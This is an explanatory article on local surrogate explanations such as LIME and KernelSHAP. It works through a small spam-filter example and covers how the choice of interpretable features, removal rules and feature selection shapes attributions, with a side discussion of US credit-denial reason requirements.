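# Which features local explanations can name: limits for tabular, text and image data

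## How a local surrogate explanation is made

A local explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction for a single input, such as why one applicant's credit score was low or why one e-mail went to the spam folder. It does not describe the model as a whole. A feature that matters a great deal across a dataset may not matter for a particular prediction, and vice versa. The explanation is usually a short list of parts of the input, each with a number called its attribution. This is the part's share in the prediction, positive if the part raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

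The methods described here treat the model as a black box. They use only its inputs and outputs, so the same software works for a random forest and a neural network. To explain the output for one input, they run the model on altered copies of that input and fit a much simpler model, called the surrogate model, to the results. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum, and the user sees its weights as attributions.

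*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method of this kind. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21,343 papers had cited LIME by January 2025. In one of the original examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of the held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation helped reveal that the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

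### From the input to a weighted sum

The procedure is easiest to follow on an example small enough to work out by hand. An imaginary spam filter gives the three-word message *free prize meeting* a spam probability of 0.80.

The model input to a real filter is a set of numbers. These may be word embeddings, which mean nothing to a reader. An image classifier similarly receives three colour values for every pixel. LIME therefore also describes the input in units that a person can name, called interpretable features. For text they are words, and for images they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. Each feature is marked 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, so the full three-word message is (1, 1, 1). This vector, with the rule for turning it back into a model input, is the interpretable representation. It limits what any explanation can express. For example,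 Ribeiro and colleagues point out that superpixels cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro".

Next, LIME switches features off at random. For text, it first draws the number of words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then deletes that many words at random (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). A typical copy therefore lacks about half of its words, which makes it much further from the original than the word "local" might suggest.

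LIME then converts each altered vector into an input that the model can read. The removal rule determines what replaces a feature that is off. For text, the default is to delete the word, so the vector (1, 0, 1) becomes the message *free meeting*, and the filter returns a spam probability of 0.30 for it. LIME repeats this a few thousand times and fits a weighted sum of the on/off values to the outputs. Copies that resemble the original more closely count more in the fit.

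Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the original input and $f$ the black-box model. For a classifier, $f(x)$ is the probability of the single class under explanation. $G$ is the family of surrogate models on offer, in this case linear ones, and $g$ is a member of it. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ in the neighbourhood of $x$, and the function $\pi_x$ defines that neighbourhood. $\Omega(g)$ measures how complicated $g$ is. The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the surrogate with the lowest total. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, and the weights come from an exponential kernel:

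$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{(z,z')\in\mathcal{Z}}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

In these formulas, $z'$ is an altered on/off vector, $z$ is the model input it maps back to, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of all such pairs. $D$ is a distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast a copy loses weight as it differs more from the original.

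Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty $\Omega$ to zero for up to $K$ non-zero coefficients and to infinity for more. Solving this exactly is intractable, so they approximate the solution by first choosing $K$ features and then fitting their coefficients by least squares, a procedure they call K-LASSO. The running time depends mostly on how long the model takes to make predictions. With 5,000 copies, an explanation took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for the Inception image network.

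### The three-word message, worked through

The spam example has three features, which give only eight possible on/off vectors, so we can use all of them instead of sampling at random. Let $D$ be the Euclidean distance between on/off vectors, so that $D^2$ is the number of deleted words, and let $\sigma$ be 1.2. Each deletion then roughly halves the weight.

| free | prize | meeting | Filter's output | Weight | Surrogate's output |
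|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.07 |

Weighted least squares gives

$$g(z') = 0.07 + 0.40\cdot\text{free} + 0.40\cdot\text{prize} - 0.10\cdot\text{meeting}$$

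and the last three coefficients are the explanation. "Free" and "prize" count towards spam, and "meeting" counts a little against it.

The surrogate's fidelity is how closely the last column matches the filter's own outputs. The LIME software reports it as an R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Here the weighted R² is high, about 0.94, even though the surrogate gives the word "meeting" alone a spam probability below zero, as a linear fit easily can.

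The coefficient of 0.40 for "free" depends on the kernel width. "Free" adds 0.20 to the output when "prize" is missing and 0.50 when "prize" is present. Together the two words add 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects, and a weighted sum of single words has no term for that. The fit has to spread the extra 0.30 over the two coefficients and the intercept, and the kernel width determines how. "Free" gets 0.35 when the width is very large, because all eight copies then count alike, and 0.50 when it is very small, because only the original and its nearest copies matter. The 0.50 equals the drop in output when "free" is deleted from the full message. "Meeting" gets −0.10 at every width because its effect does not depend on the other words.

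When a model has interactions, the kernel width partly determines what the explanation measures, and nobody seems to have a good rule for setting it. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it for text and find the default unsatisfactory. In one of their experiments, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, for the same document and model.

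### The Shapley value and KernelSHAP

A second family of methods divides the credit with a formula from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to share out a joint payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players. Let $F$ be the set of all $M$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in the subset $S$ are on and the rest are off. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

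$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when the features in $S$ are already on. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random order. In words: switch the features on one at a time in random order, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all the orders.

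In the spam example, "prize" comes before "free" in three of the six orders. "Free" adds 0.50 to the filter's output in those orders and 0.20 in the other three, so its Shapley value is 0.35. "Prize" has the same value by symmetry, and "meeting" has −0.10. The three values sum to 0.60, the difference between the filter's output on an empty message (0.20) and on the full one (0.80). The intercept and coefficients of the LIME fit above sum to 0.77 rather than 0.80.

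Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into the method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They treat LIME and several other methods as instances of one form, a constant plus one term for each feature that is on, and prove that only the Shapley values have three properties within that form. The first, local accuracy, is that the sum equals the model's output. The second is that a feature absent from the input gets zero. The third, consistency, is that if a change to the model makes a feature contribute at least as much as before, whichever other features are on, its attribution does not fall. The proof assumes that the features and the rule for removing them have already been chosen, and doesn't show which to choose.

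Computing the formula directly needs the model's output for all $2^M$ subsets, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, according to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Lundberg and Lee's way round this is KernelSHAP, which is LIME's regression again with two changes. It drops the complexity penalty $\Omega$, and it replaces the exponential kernel with the weight

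$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features that are on and $\binom{M}{|z'|}$ is the number of vectors with that many ones. With these weights, least squares over all the vectors returns the Shapley values exactly. In practice the software fits a sample of vectors and gets an estimate.

The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, so the surrogate must match the model exactly in those two cases. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) therefore states the problem as ordinary weighted least squares with two constraints. The intercept must equal the model's output with all features off, and the intercept plus all the attributions must equal the output with all features on. In the spam example, the other six copies each get a weight of 1/3, and the constrained fit gives the correct attributions of 0.35, 0.35 and −0.10.

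With more features, the two kernels weight the copies very differently. For 15 features, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 1/15 to a copy with a single feature on and the same to a copy with a single feature off, while a copy with seven features on gets about 0.00004. LIME's kernel falls steadily with distance, so a copy with a single feature on is among those that count least. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a precursor to the KernelSHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee report that the choice between these two kernels significantly changes how non-linear effects are divided among the features. The same happens on a small scale in the spam filter, where "meeting" keeps its −0.10 under both kernels but the credit for the joint effect of "free" and "prize" is divided differently.

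The uniqueness proof does not clearly establish that the Shapley weighting is the right one. A user who wants to know how removing only "free" from this message would change the prediction needs the narrow-kernel value, 0.50. The Shapley value, 0.35, averages over messages that lack most of their words, so it does not measure the effect of that single removal, but it is a reasonable choice for a user who wants the numbers to add up to the prediction.

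### What "feature", "off" and "near" mean by default

Almost every part of this procedure can be changed. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) complain that people mistake LIME for the whole family of surrogate explanations. They divide the family into three parts that a user can swap: the interpretable representation, the sampling of altered copies, and the model fitted to them. For example, replacing the weighted sum with a small decision tree produces if-then conditions. But most people run LIME with the default settings given in the package's documentation. These settings then determine what the explanation means, and they differ considerably between kinds of data.

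| Data | A feature is | Off means | Near means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | a column whose value lies in the same quarter of the training data as the explained row's value; for categories, the same category | a value from another quarter, or another category | Euclidean distance between on/off vectors, kernel width 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Text | a distinct word, however often it occurs | every occurrence deleted | cosine distance between on/off vectors, kernel width 0.25 (25 in the code, which multiplies the distances by 100) |
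| Images | a superpixel | the patch greyed out or filled with an average colour | cosine distance, kernel width 0.25 |

For each numerical column in a table, LIME picks one of four quartile ranges at random and then draws a new value from that range (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). A column that counts as "on" therefore stays in the same range as in the explained row but does not keep its exact value. KernelSHAP does not use ranges. Its feature is the column itself, with the exact value from the explained row. When a column is "off", KernelSHAP averages over values that the column might have taken. Whether those values have to fit the columns that stay on matters a lot when columns are correlated.

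The widths in the last column are hard to compare by eye, partly because the code divides by twice the squared width, while Ribeiro and colleagues divide by the squared width itself. A text copy with half of its words deleted keeps about 50% of the original's weight, and one with nine words in ten deleted keeps about 2%. The default for tables reduces the weights much less, so a copy with every column switched off still keeps about 41%, however many columns there are. Such a surrogate seems local only in that its features refer to the ranges in which the explained row lies.

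Anyone who runs one of these methods makes three choices, though the defaults make them easy to miss. The first is which features to use, because the surrogate can give weight only to features in the on/off vector. The second is the removal rule, which can move all of one feature's credit to another. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two columns, $f = x_1 x_2$, at the input (1, 1). If "off" means zero for both columns, each gets half the credit. If the first column's reference value is 1 instead, switching it off changes nothing, and the second column gets all the credit. For images, the LIME package has a parameter for the colour that replaces a missing superpixel, but its documentation entry contains only the word "TODO".

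The third choice is the number of features shown. The package returns up to ten for tables and text and highlights five superpixels in a picture. Ribeiro and colleagues kept the number constant in their experiments and left other values to future work. In the spam example, a limit of two would keep "free" and "prize" at 0.40 each and drop "meeting", the only word in the message that counted against spam.

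## Which features an explanation may name

Choosing how many features to show requires first deciding what can count as a feature. The words of the spam message were an obvious choice. The choice is harder when a model works on numbers that have no everyday name, or when what changes the output is not a part of the input.

### Model inputs and interpretable features

Model inputs and interpretable features sometimes coincide, but data preparation often pulls them apart. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, illustrate this with a public dataset about a national forest in Colorado. Each row describes a patch of 30 by 30 metres, and the task is to predict the type of forest that covers it. Here are three patches in four different forms:

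| Form | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation as recorded | 3,179 m | 3,123 m | 2,157 m |
| Standardised elevation | 0.784 | 0.584 | −2.87 |
| First principal component | −1.965 | 2.278 | −0.851 |
| Ecological zone | subalpine | subalpine | foothills |

Standardising means subtracting the column's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so patch A's elevation is 0.784 standard deviations above average. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the columns with weighted sums of them, chosen so that the first few sums account for most of the variation. A and B differ by only 56 metres in elevation, but their first components are far apart because the sum also includes other columns.

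An explanation can show 3,179 metres instead of 0.784 without losing information, because anyone who knows the average and the standard deviation can convert one to the other. "Subalpine" is a riskier translation because it drops the exact elevation, and a model may well give different predictions for two patches in the same zone.

### The argument for translating

The argument for interpretable features is that readers have to understand the units of an explanation but often cannot understand the model's own inputs, so the explanation has to use other units. Ribeiro and colleagues make roughly this argument for LIME, although they conclude only that the units "may need to be different".

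An explanation must use units that its readers understand, so the choice of units depends on who the readers are. Zytek and colleagues distinguish developers, theorists, ethicists, decision makers and the people affected by the decisions. A developer who suspects an error in the data preparation understands standardised values and needs to see them, but a social worker deciding whether to investigate a report of child abuse has no use for them.

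People often can't understand model inputs such as pixels and word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a long list of numbers, none of which has a name. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) points out that people can often understand table columns as they are. But a readable table can become unreadable before it reaches the model, as the forest data show.

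Even when both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A developer could instead build a model whose inputs people understand, or teach readers the model's existing units. The argument also needs the premise that an account in the new units is still true of the model.

One objection is that the spam filter may have no internal unit for the word "free", since it receives embeddings and does arithmetic on them. An explanation that gives "free" a weight of 0.40 may then describe something the filter does not compute.

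The explanation is a claim about the filter's outputs, not about the steps that produce them. Deleting "free" from the full message lowers the output from 0.80 to 0.30 however the filter works inside, and anyone can check this by running the filter twice.

This reply seems right, but only if each on/off vector corresponds to one definite model input. Sokol and Flach note that text and images meet this requirement once the user has chosen the text processing and the fill colour. Ranges of a table column do not meet it, because LIME draws the replacement value at random, so the attribution partly reflects the draw.

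A translated explanation can also be accurate and still mislead. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts reoffending and assigns a higher risk to Black people. A developer could hide this by putting race into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". Suppose switching off the group lowers one person's risk score by 0.25, and race alone accounts for 0.20 of this. The attribution of 0.25 is correct, but it hides the effect of race, which the reader most needs to know about.

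### Four conditions, and why they conflict

Let $h$ be the rule that turns an on/off vector $z'$ back into a model input, so that the model's output for the vector is $f(h(z'))$. Ideally, the features in an explanation would meet four conditions:

1. The reader understands the feature, and knows what it would mean for it to be on or off.
2. The model's output depends on it. Changing its entry in $z'$ from 1 to 0 changes $f(h(z'))$ for at least one setting of the other entries.
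3. It can go off alone. The altered input could occur in reality, with everything else as it was.
4. The set of features can express what the model does. With $M$ features, $h$ can produce at most $2^M$ altered inputs (if it involves no random draws), and some of these have to isolate the change that matters to the output.

The last condition applies to the whole set, so a list of individually good features can fail it.

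The conditions can conflict even in a very small model. Suppose a lender's model receives an applicant's debt, income and debt-to-income ratio, and its risk score is the ratio. The applicant owes 20,000 and earns 40,000, so the score is 0.5. A feature is "off" when it takes the value of a reference applicant who owes 10,000 and earns 50,000, and so scores 0.2.

If the explanation names all three columns, the ratio gets the whole difference of 0.30 and the other two get nothing. This matches what the model computes. But the altered row combines a debt of 20,000 and an income of 40,000 with a ratio of 0.2, which is arithmetically impossible, so the ratio fails the third condition.

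The alternative is to name only debt and income and to recalculate the ratio each time. Every altered row is then possible. Switching off debt lowers the score by 0.25 if income is on and by 0.20 if it is off. Switching off income lowers it by 0.10 if debt is on and by 0.05 if it is off. The Shapley values are the averages, 0.225 for debt and 0.075 for income. But these two values don't show that doubling both debt and income would leave the score unchanged, so the explanation now fails the fourth condition.

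Switching off one feature at a time is also a problem for images, because neighbouring patches often carry much the same information. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) divided a photograph into eleven patches and explained a neural network's 83% probability for "Eskimo dog". LIME gave two adjacent patches weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first visible, the network still gave "Eskimo dog" 77%, and uncovering the second raised this to just 81%. A reader who took the 0.3 as the second patch's own contribution would expect it to add much more than four percentage points. The colour used to cover hidden patches may also have played a part, since it left some outlines visible.

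### Sepia photographs and other hard cases

Ribeiro and colleagues' "retro" classifier is the clearest failure of the fourth condition. In an invented version of it, the "retro" score is the share of the picture with a brownish tint, and LIME divides a sepia street scene into ten equal patches. If switching a patch "off" turns it grey, each greyed patch lowers the score by 0.1, so every patch gets an attribution of 0.1 and the user sees ten equally important pieces of a street. If switching it off fills it with its own average colour, the patch stays brown, the score stays at 1, and every attribution is zero.

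Checking the surrogate's fidelity wouldn't help here, because the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs perfectly under both removal rules. The missing feature is the tint of the whole picture, with neutral colours as its "off" state. An explanation with only this feature would give it the full score. The same feature would be useless to someone who wanted to know which part of a photograph led to the label "dog".

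The table applies the four conditions to this and several other cases.

| What the explanation names | Reader understands it | Output depends on it | Can go off alone | Set can express the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, for the "retro" classifier | yes | depends on the fill colour | yes | no |
| Principal components that the model receives | no | usually | not always, as the result may imply impossible column values | yes |
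| Single dimensions of a word embedding | no | usually | rarely, as the result is seldom the embedding of any word | yes |
| Debt, income and their ratio | yes | on the ratio | no | yes |
| Debt and income, with the ratio recalculated | yes | yes | yes | not fully |
| A column that the model never received | yes | no | no, as there is nothing to switch | no |

An explanation of a model that uses principal components can still name the original columns if the data from before the PCA step is available. The explainer can treat the PCA and the model together as one black box, alter the original columns, and let the software recalculate every component. The same method works for embeddings if the explainer deletes whole words. In both cases the reader gets familiar units, and each altered copy still goes through the computation that the model uses.

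A local explanation has no basis for naming a column that the model never received. A lender's model might receive applicants' postcodes but not their race, even though postcodes partly predict race. If the postcode stays the same, changing an applicant's race cannot change the output. An investigator can still compare the model's outputs across racial groups, and probably should, but the comparison describes many people and does not explain one prediction. Some removal rules nonetheless give credit to a column that the model does not use.

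### What makes a feature understandable

The condition that readers understand a feature hides several distinct requirements. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that discuss interpretable features and found that only 30 offered any definition or measure, however brief. Seven of these defined interpretable features as ones that humans select or engineer, or as ones that resemble them. The team found this too thin for the five settings in which it had worked, such as child welfare and heart surgery, and proposed a finer set of properties:

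| Property | Meaning | A feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | uses vocabulary that the reader knows | "x12" |
| Human-worded | uses the reader's natural phrasing | "role of child is sibling is FALSE" |
| Understandable | refers to a real-world quantity that the reader can reason about | the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | the reader has reason to think it is related to the outcome | a car's colour, for predicting its top speed |
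| Abstract concept | combines several columns into an idea from the reader's field, such as a student's "participation" | a single raw measurement |
| Trackable | can be traced to the raw data behind it | a filled-in value with no flag |
| Simulatable | the reader could recalculate it | "test grade over time", which might be a slope or a difference |

Not every reader needs every property, and Zytek and colleagues call the taxonomy partial. It covers tables and time series turned into tables, and mostly subdivides the first of the four conditions. Its "predictive" property means that a feature correlates with the true outcome, while the second condition concerns the model's output. A model can ignore a column that predicts the outcome well and rely on one that doesn't. The taxonomy has no property for whether a feature can be switched off on its own or for what the whole set can express.

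The evidence from users comes largely from the team's own projects. In one, child-welfare screeners received a risk score from 1 to 20 with an explanation of how much each feature contributed. Most of their confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the type of model or explanation. They preferred the wording "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: FALSE". Better wording would not have helped with another feature, which was understandable but not meaningful. An expert saw that two parents' missing dates of birth lowered the risk score and could not imagine why this would protect a child.

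Combining several features into one can make an explanation easier for some readers to use and harder for others. Screeners had too many numbers to take in, so Zytek and colleagues suggest adding up several kinds of abuse referral into a single count. But six clinicians who looked at SHAP explanations of surgical risk found some aggregated features, such as an average heart rate, harder to interpret than the original signal. Security analysts also found the relevant log entries more useful than features computed from them, because they needed to check the specific internet domains that a suspect machine had looked up.

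Few researchers have measured understanding directly, and Zytek and colleagues found only one paper in their review that did so with users. Yadav and colleagues gave 35 online workers the definition and formula of each feature and asked them to calculate its value on new data. Somebody could pass this test by following the formula without seeing why the feature matters. Zhang and colleagues asked people to pick the superpixels they thought most important for recognising an object. Participants then classified images from superpixels selected by either humans or SHAP. The human choices were not necessarily more helpful than SHAP's.

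These results suggest that features which look natural to people may not be the most informative, even for people. They do not show how much anyone's decisions would improve with better features. In the child-welfare study, Zytek and colleagues describe what confused the screeners but give no figures on whether clearer features changed their judgements.

### The features determine the question

Sokol and Flach argue that the interpretable representation "defines the question that the explanation answers". Their example is a food that contains 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams. If the feature is "exactly 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams", foods with no sugar and foods made entirely of sugar both count as "off", and the attribution describes what would happen if the amount were anything other than 70 grams. If the feature is "high sugar content", the attribution answers a question that a shopper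 might ask.

The same goes for the earlier cases. Explaining the "retro" prediction with patches as features means asking which part of the picture matters, and that question has no useful answer for that classifier. The lender's explanation shows what debt and income each contribute if it uses them as features, and whether their proportion matters if it uses the ratio. Two explanations of one prediction can therefore give different numbers without either being wrong.

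According to Sokol and Flach, many explainers rely on generic, automatic representations because tailoring one to a particular audience, or even to a single input, is hard to do at scale. As a result, the default settings often determine which question the explanation answers. A user who doesn't know this may mistake the answer to "what if this column's value were in another quarter of the data?" for the answer to "what should I change?".

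### The reasons in a US credit denial

US credit law is fairly definite about what a reason may name. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must disclose the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no required number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help the applicant.

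The rule requires a lender to name the principal reasons the model used, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with creditworthiness. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it. The stated reason must also match the factor exactly. The regulation's Appendix C, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, gives the example of a lender that considers only references from banks. Its notice should cite "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". A label like "socioeconomic factors" would presumably be too vague. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the residence was too short.

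The commentary also describes two ways of picking reasons from a credit score, which can give different answers. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score or of all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of residence and 15 for bank references. Applicants who just passed average 20 and 18 points, and all applicants average 22 and 35. The applicant's largest shortfall is in length of residence when compared with those who just passed (10 points, against 3 for bank references), but in bank references when compared with all applicants (20 points, against 12 for length of residence). The lender may use either method, or another that gives substantially similar results.

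Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, but a neural network does not produce these scores. The commentary does not mention LIME or Shapley values. It also leaves some doubt about what a lender should cite if its model scores principal components. The lender considered the original columns but did not score them separately, and an applicant would learn nothing from a notice that cited "component 3". Translating the components back to columns seems sensible, but the commentary doesn't discuss it.

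The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in 2026, apparently without changing these notice rules. The changes listed on its *12 CFR Part 1002* page concern discrimination law, special credit programmes and data on small-business lending. The first amendment took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The second removed "denial-reason data" from what lenders report about small-business loans, not from the notices that applicants receive. However, the CFPB had already withdrawn two relevant circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. One, from 2022, covered denial notices for decisions based on complex algorithms, and the other, from 2023, covered the sample forms. The commentary was still on the CFPB's website in August 2026.

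### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid most of these difficulties by not translating. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation that agreed with a black box on every input would be the same model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and its readers may not know which. She also argues that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones when the data come in meaningful columns. If so, a lender or a court has little reason to use a model that needs a separate explanation.

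This argument is strong for tabular data. If a model adds up points for a few understandable columns, the features people read about are the ones the model uses, so the first two conditions no longer conflict. A lender with such a model can take its reasons directly from the score.

But a simple model is not enough by itself. Ribeiro and colleagues had already noted that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can inspect every weight. The child-welfare model was a linear regression on more than 400 features that people had designed by hand and labelled in ordinary language, and it still confused the screeners. This is consistent with Rudin's call for models that people can follow, but it shows that a linear model isn't necessarily one of them.

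Zytek and colleagues warn that restricting a model to features people find meaningful could also lower its performance and keep it from picking up real patterns that nobody expected, some of which might be valuable to science. They do not measure these effects, which probably vary a good deal. The effects may be small in lending, where experts have studied the useful columns for decades.

Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to images and free text, where the data are not organized in meaningful columns. She points to neural networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, but someone still has to check that people understand these parts. Her proposal also gives little help to an auditor who has to examine another company's model and cannot rebuild it, because the auditor still has to decide which features the explanation should name.

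## Choosing a few features to show

An auditor who has chosen understandable features may still have too many of them. A film review can contain hundreds of different words, so LIME shows only K features. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the purpose with the example of a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare this short list with what she knows about the disease.

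Choosing K, the number of features to show, is mostly a matter of judgement. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest it could be as large as the user can handle. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, allow at most ten words because they believe that showing a large part of a text would not help. According to the official commentary on US credit denials, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

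Cutting features can remove something the reader would want to know while hardly affecting the surrogate's fidelity. In the spam example, dropping "meeting", the only word that counts against spam, lowers the weighted R² only from 0.94 to 0.91. The other two coefficients stay the same because the presence of one word does not correlate with the presence of another in the weighted copies. If "meeting" had usually disappeared together with "free", part of the −0.10 coefficient for "meeting" would have shifted to "free" in the new fit.

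### Three ways to pick the features

The original LIME paper uses K-LASSO. The lasso is a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_i \pi_i\Bigl(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j z'_{ij}\beta_j\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

Here $y_i$ is the black-box model's output for altered copy $i$, $\pi_i$ is the copy's weight, and $z'_{ij}$ is 1 if feature $j$ is on in that copy. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When it is very large, all the coefficients are zero. As it gradually decreases, coefficients become non-zero one after another, and occasionally one returns to zero. K-LASSO lowers $\lambda$ until K features have non-zero coefficients. It then discards those coefficients, which the penalty has shrunk towards zero, and fits new ones for the same K features by weighted least squares.

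Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, describe how the usual algorithm, least angle regression, decides the order in which features enter. It starts with the feature that correlates most strongly with the outputs and moves its coefficient away from zero until a second feature correlates equally strongly with the unexplained part of the outputs. Then it moves both coefficients together until a third feature correlates as strongly as those two, and so on.

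Forward selection is simpler. It tries each feature on its own and keeps the one that gives the best fit. It then tries adding each remaining feature, keeps the best, and repeats until it has K features. Choosing five of 30 columns takes 30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 = 140 small regressions, but no further calls to the black-box model.

Largest-weight selection chooses features by fitting a single regression on all of them and keeping the K with the largest absolute weights.

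By default, the LIME software chooses features differently from the paper. According to LIME's documentation, the default setting, "auto", uses forward selection for up to six features and largest-weight selection for seven or more. The lasso path is optional. The software also uses ridge regression for the final fit, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, while the paper uses plain least squares. The manual for the R version on CRAN, the R language's package archive, gives the same selection rule. Since the default limit for tables is ten features, a user who keeps the defaults gets largest-weight selection, and results about K-LASSO do not automatically apply.

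Asking for more features can therefore change the whole list. Lightrun's *Changing the num_features parameter in explain_instance gives very different results*, a copy of a bug report, shows an extreme case. With a limit of five, a user got five features with weights between −0.41 and 0.34. With a limit of ten, none of those five appeared, and all ten features listed, including "sailing" and "handball", had a weight of zero. Another user wrote that the lists generally grew as expected below seven features and went wrong at seven or more. The change of procedure at seven is probably part of the cause, but it does not by itself explain weights of exactly zero.

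### Two copies of one column

The three procedures can give very different results when two columns contain the same information. Suppose salary and savings are uncorrelated, and a credit score rises by 1.0 per standard deviation of salary and 0.7 per standard deviation of savings. The table contains salary twice, from the application form and from the payroll, and the two columns differ only by rounding. The model uses their average, so each copy contributes 0.5.

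When the two salary columns move together in the rows a surrogate learns from, the surrogate can barely distinguish them. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit as well as 1 and 0. Ridge regression favors the even split because its penalty sums squares, and 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1² + 0². The lasso penalty sums absolute values, which total 1 in both cases, so small random differences in the sample determine which salary column enters first.

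If the explanation can show only one feature, largest-weight selection picks savings, which has a weight of 0.7, because the two salary columns split their weight between them. Forward selection and K-LASSO pick one of the salary columns and give it a weight of about 1.0. If they pick the salary from the application form, a reader would conclude that it mattered and the payroll salary did not, even though the next run might pick the payroll salary instead.

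LIME's default sampling for tables avoids this instability because it switches each column on and off independently. The two salary columns are still near-copies in the data, but their on/off entries no longer correlate, so the regression can separate the columns' effects. For an applicant whose three values each lie one standard deviation above their replacements, switching off either salary column lowers the score by 0.5, and switching off savings lowers it by 0.7.

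| How the altered rows arise | Procedure | Feature shown when K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The salary columns move together | largest weight | savings |
| The salary columns move together | forward selection or K-LASSO | either salary column, by chance |
| Each column switches independently | any of the three | savings |

Independent switching gives the same answer in nearly every run. But that answer relies on rows where the salary is high on the form and average in the payroll, and no applicant in the data has this combination. It also suggests that savings mattered most, although this person's salary, counted once, contributed 1.0.

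For text, the switches are not quite independent, because the number of deleted words varies widely from copy to copy. In a long text, the switches for any two words therefore have a correlation of about one third before weighting. This correlation is the same for every pair, so it does not depend on whether the words belong together, as "New" and "York" do.

### Features that matter only together

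Forward selection adds one feature at a time and can miss two that are useful only as a pair. Suppose a score equals income minus spending, both standardised, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. Either column alone explains 5% of the variation in the score, but together they explain all of it. A third column, the number of overdrafts, explains 10% on its own. With a limit of two features, forward selection picks overdrafts and then either income or spending, which together explain 14% of the variation. The lasso path also starts with overdrafts. Largest-weight selection, which did poorly on the duplicate columns, finds the right pair here because it fits all three columns at once.

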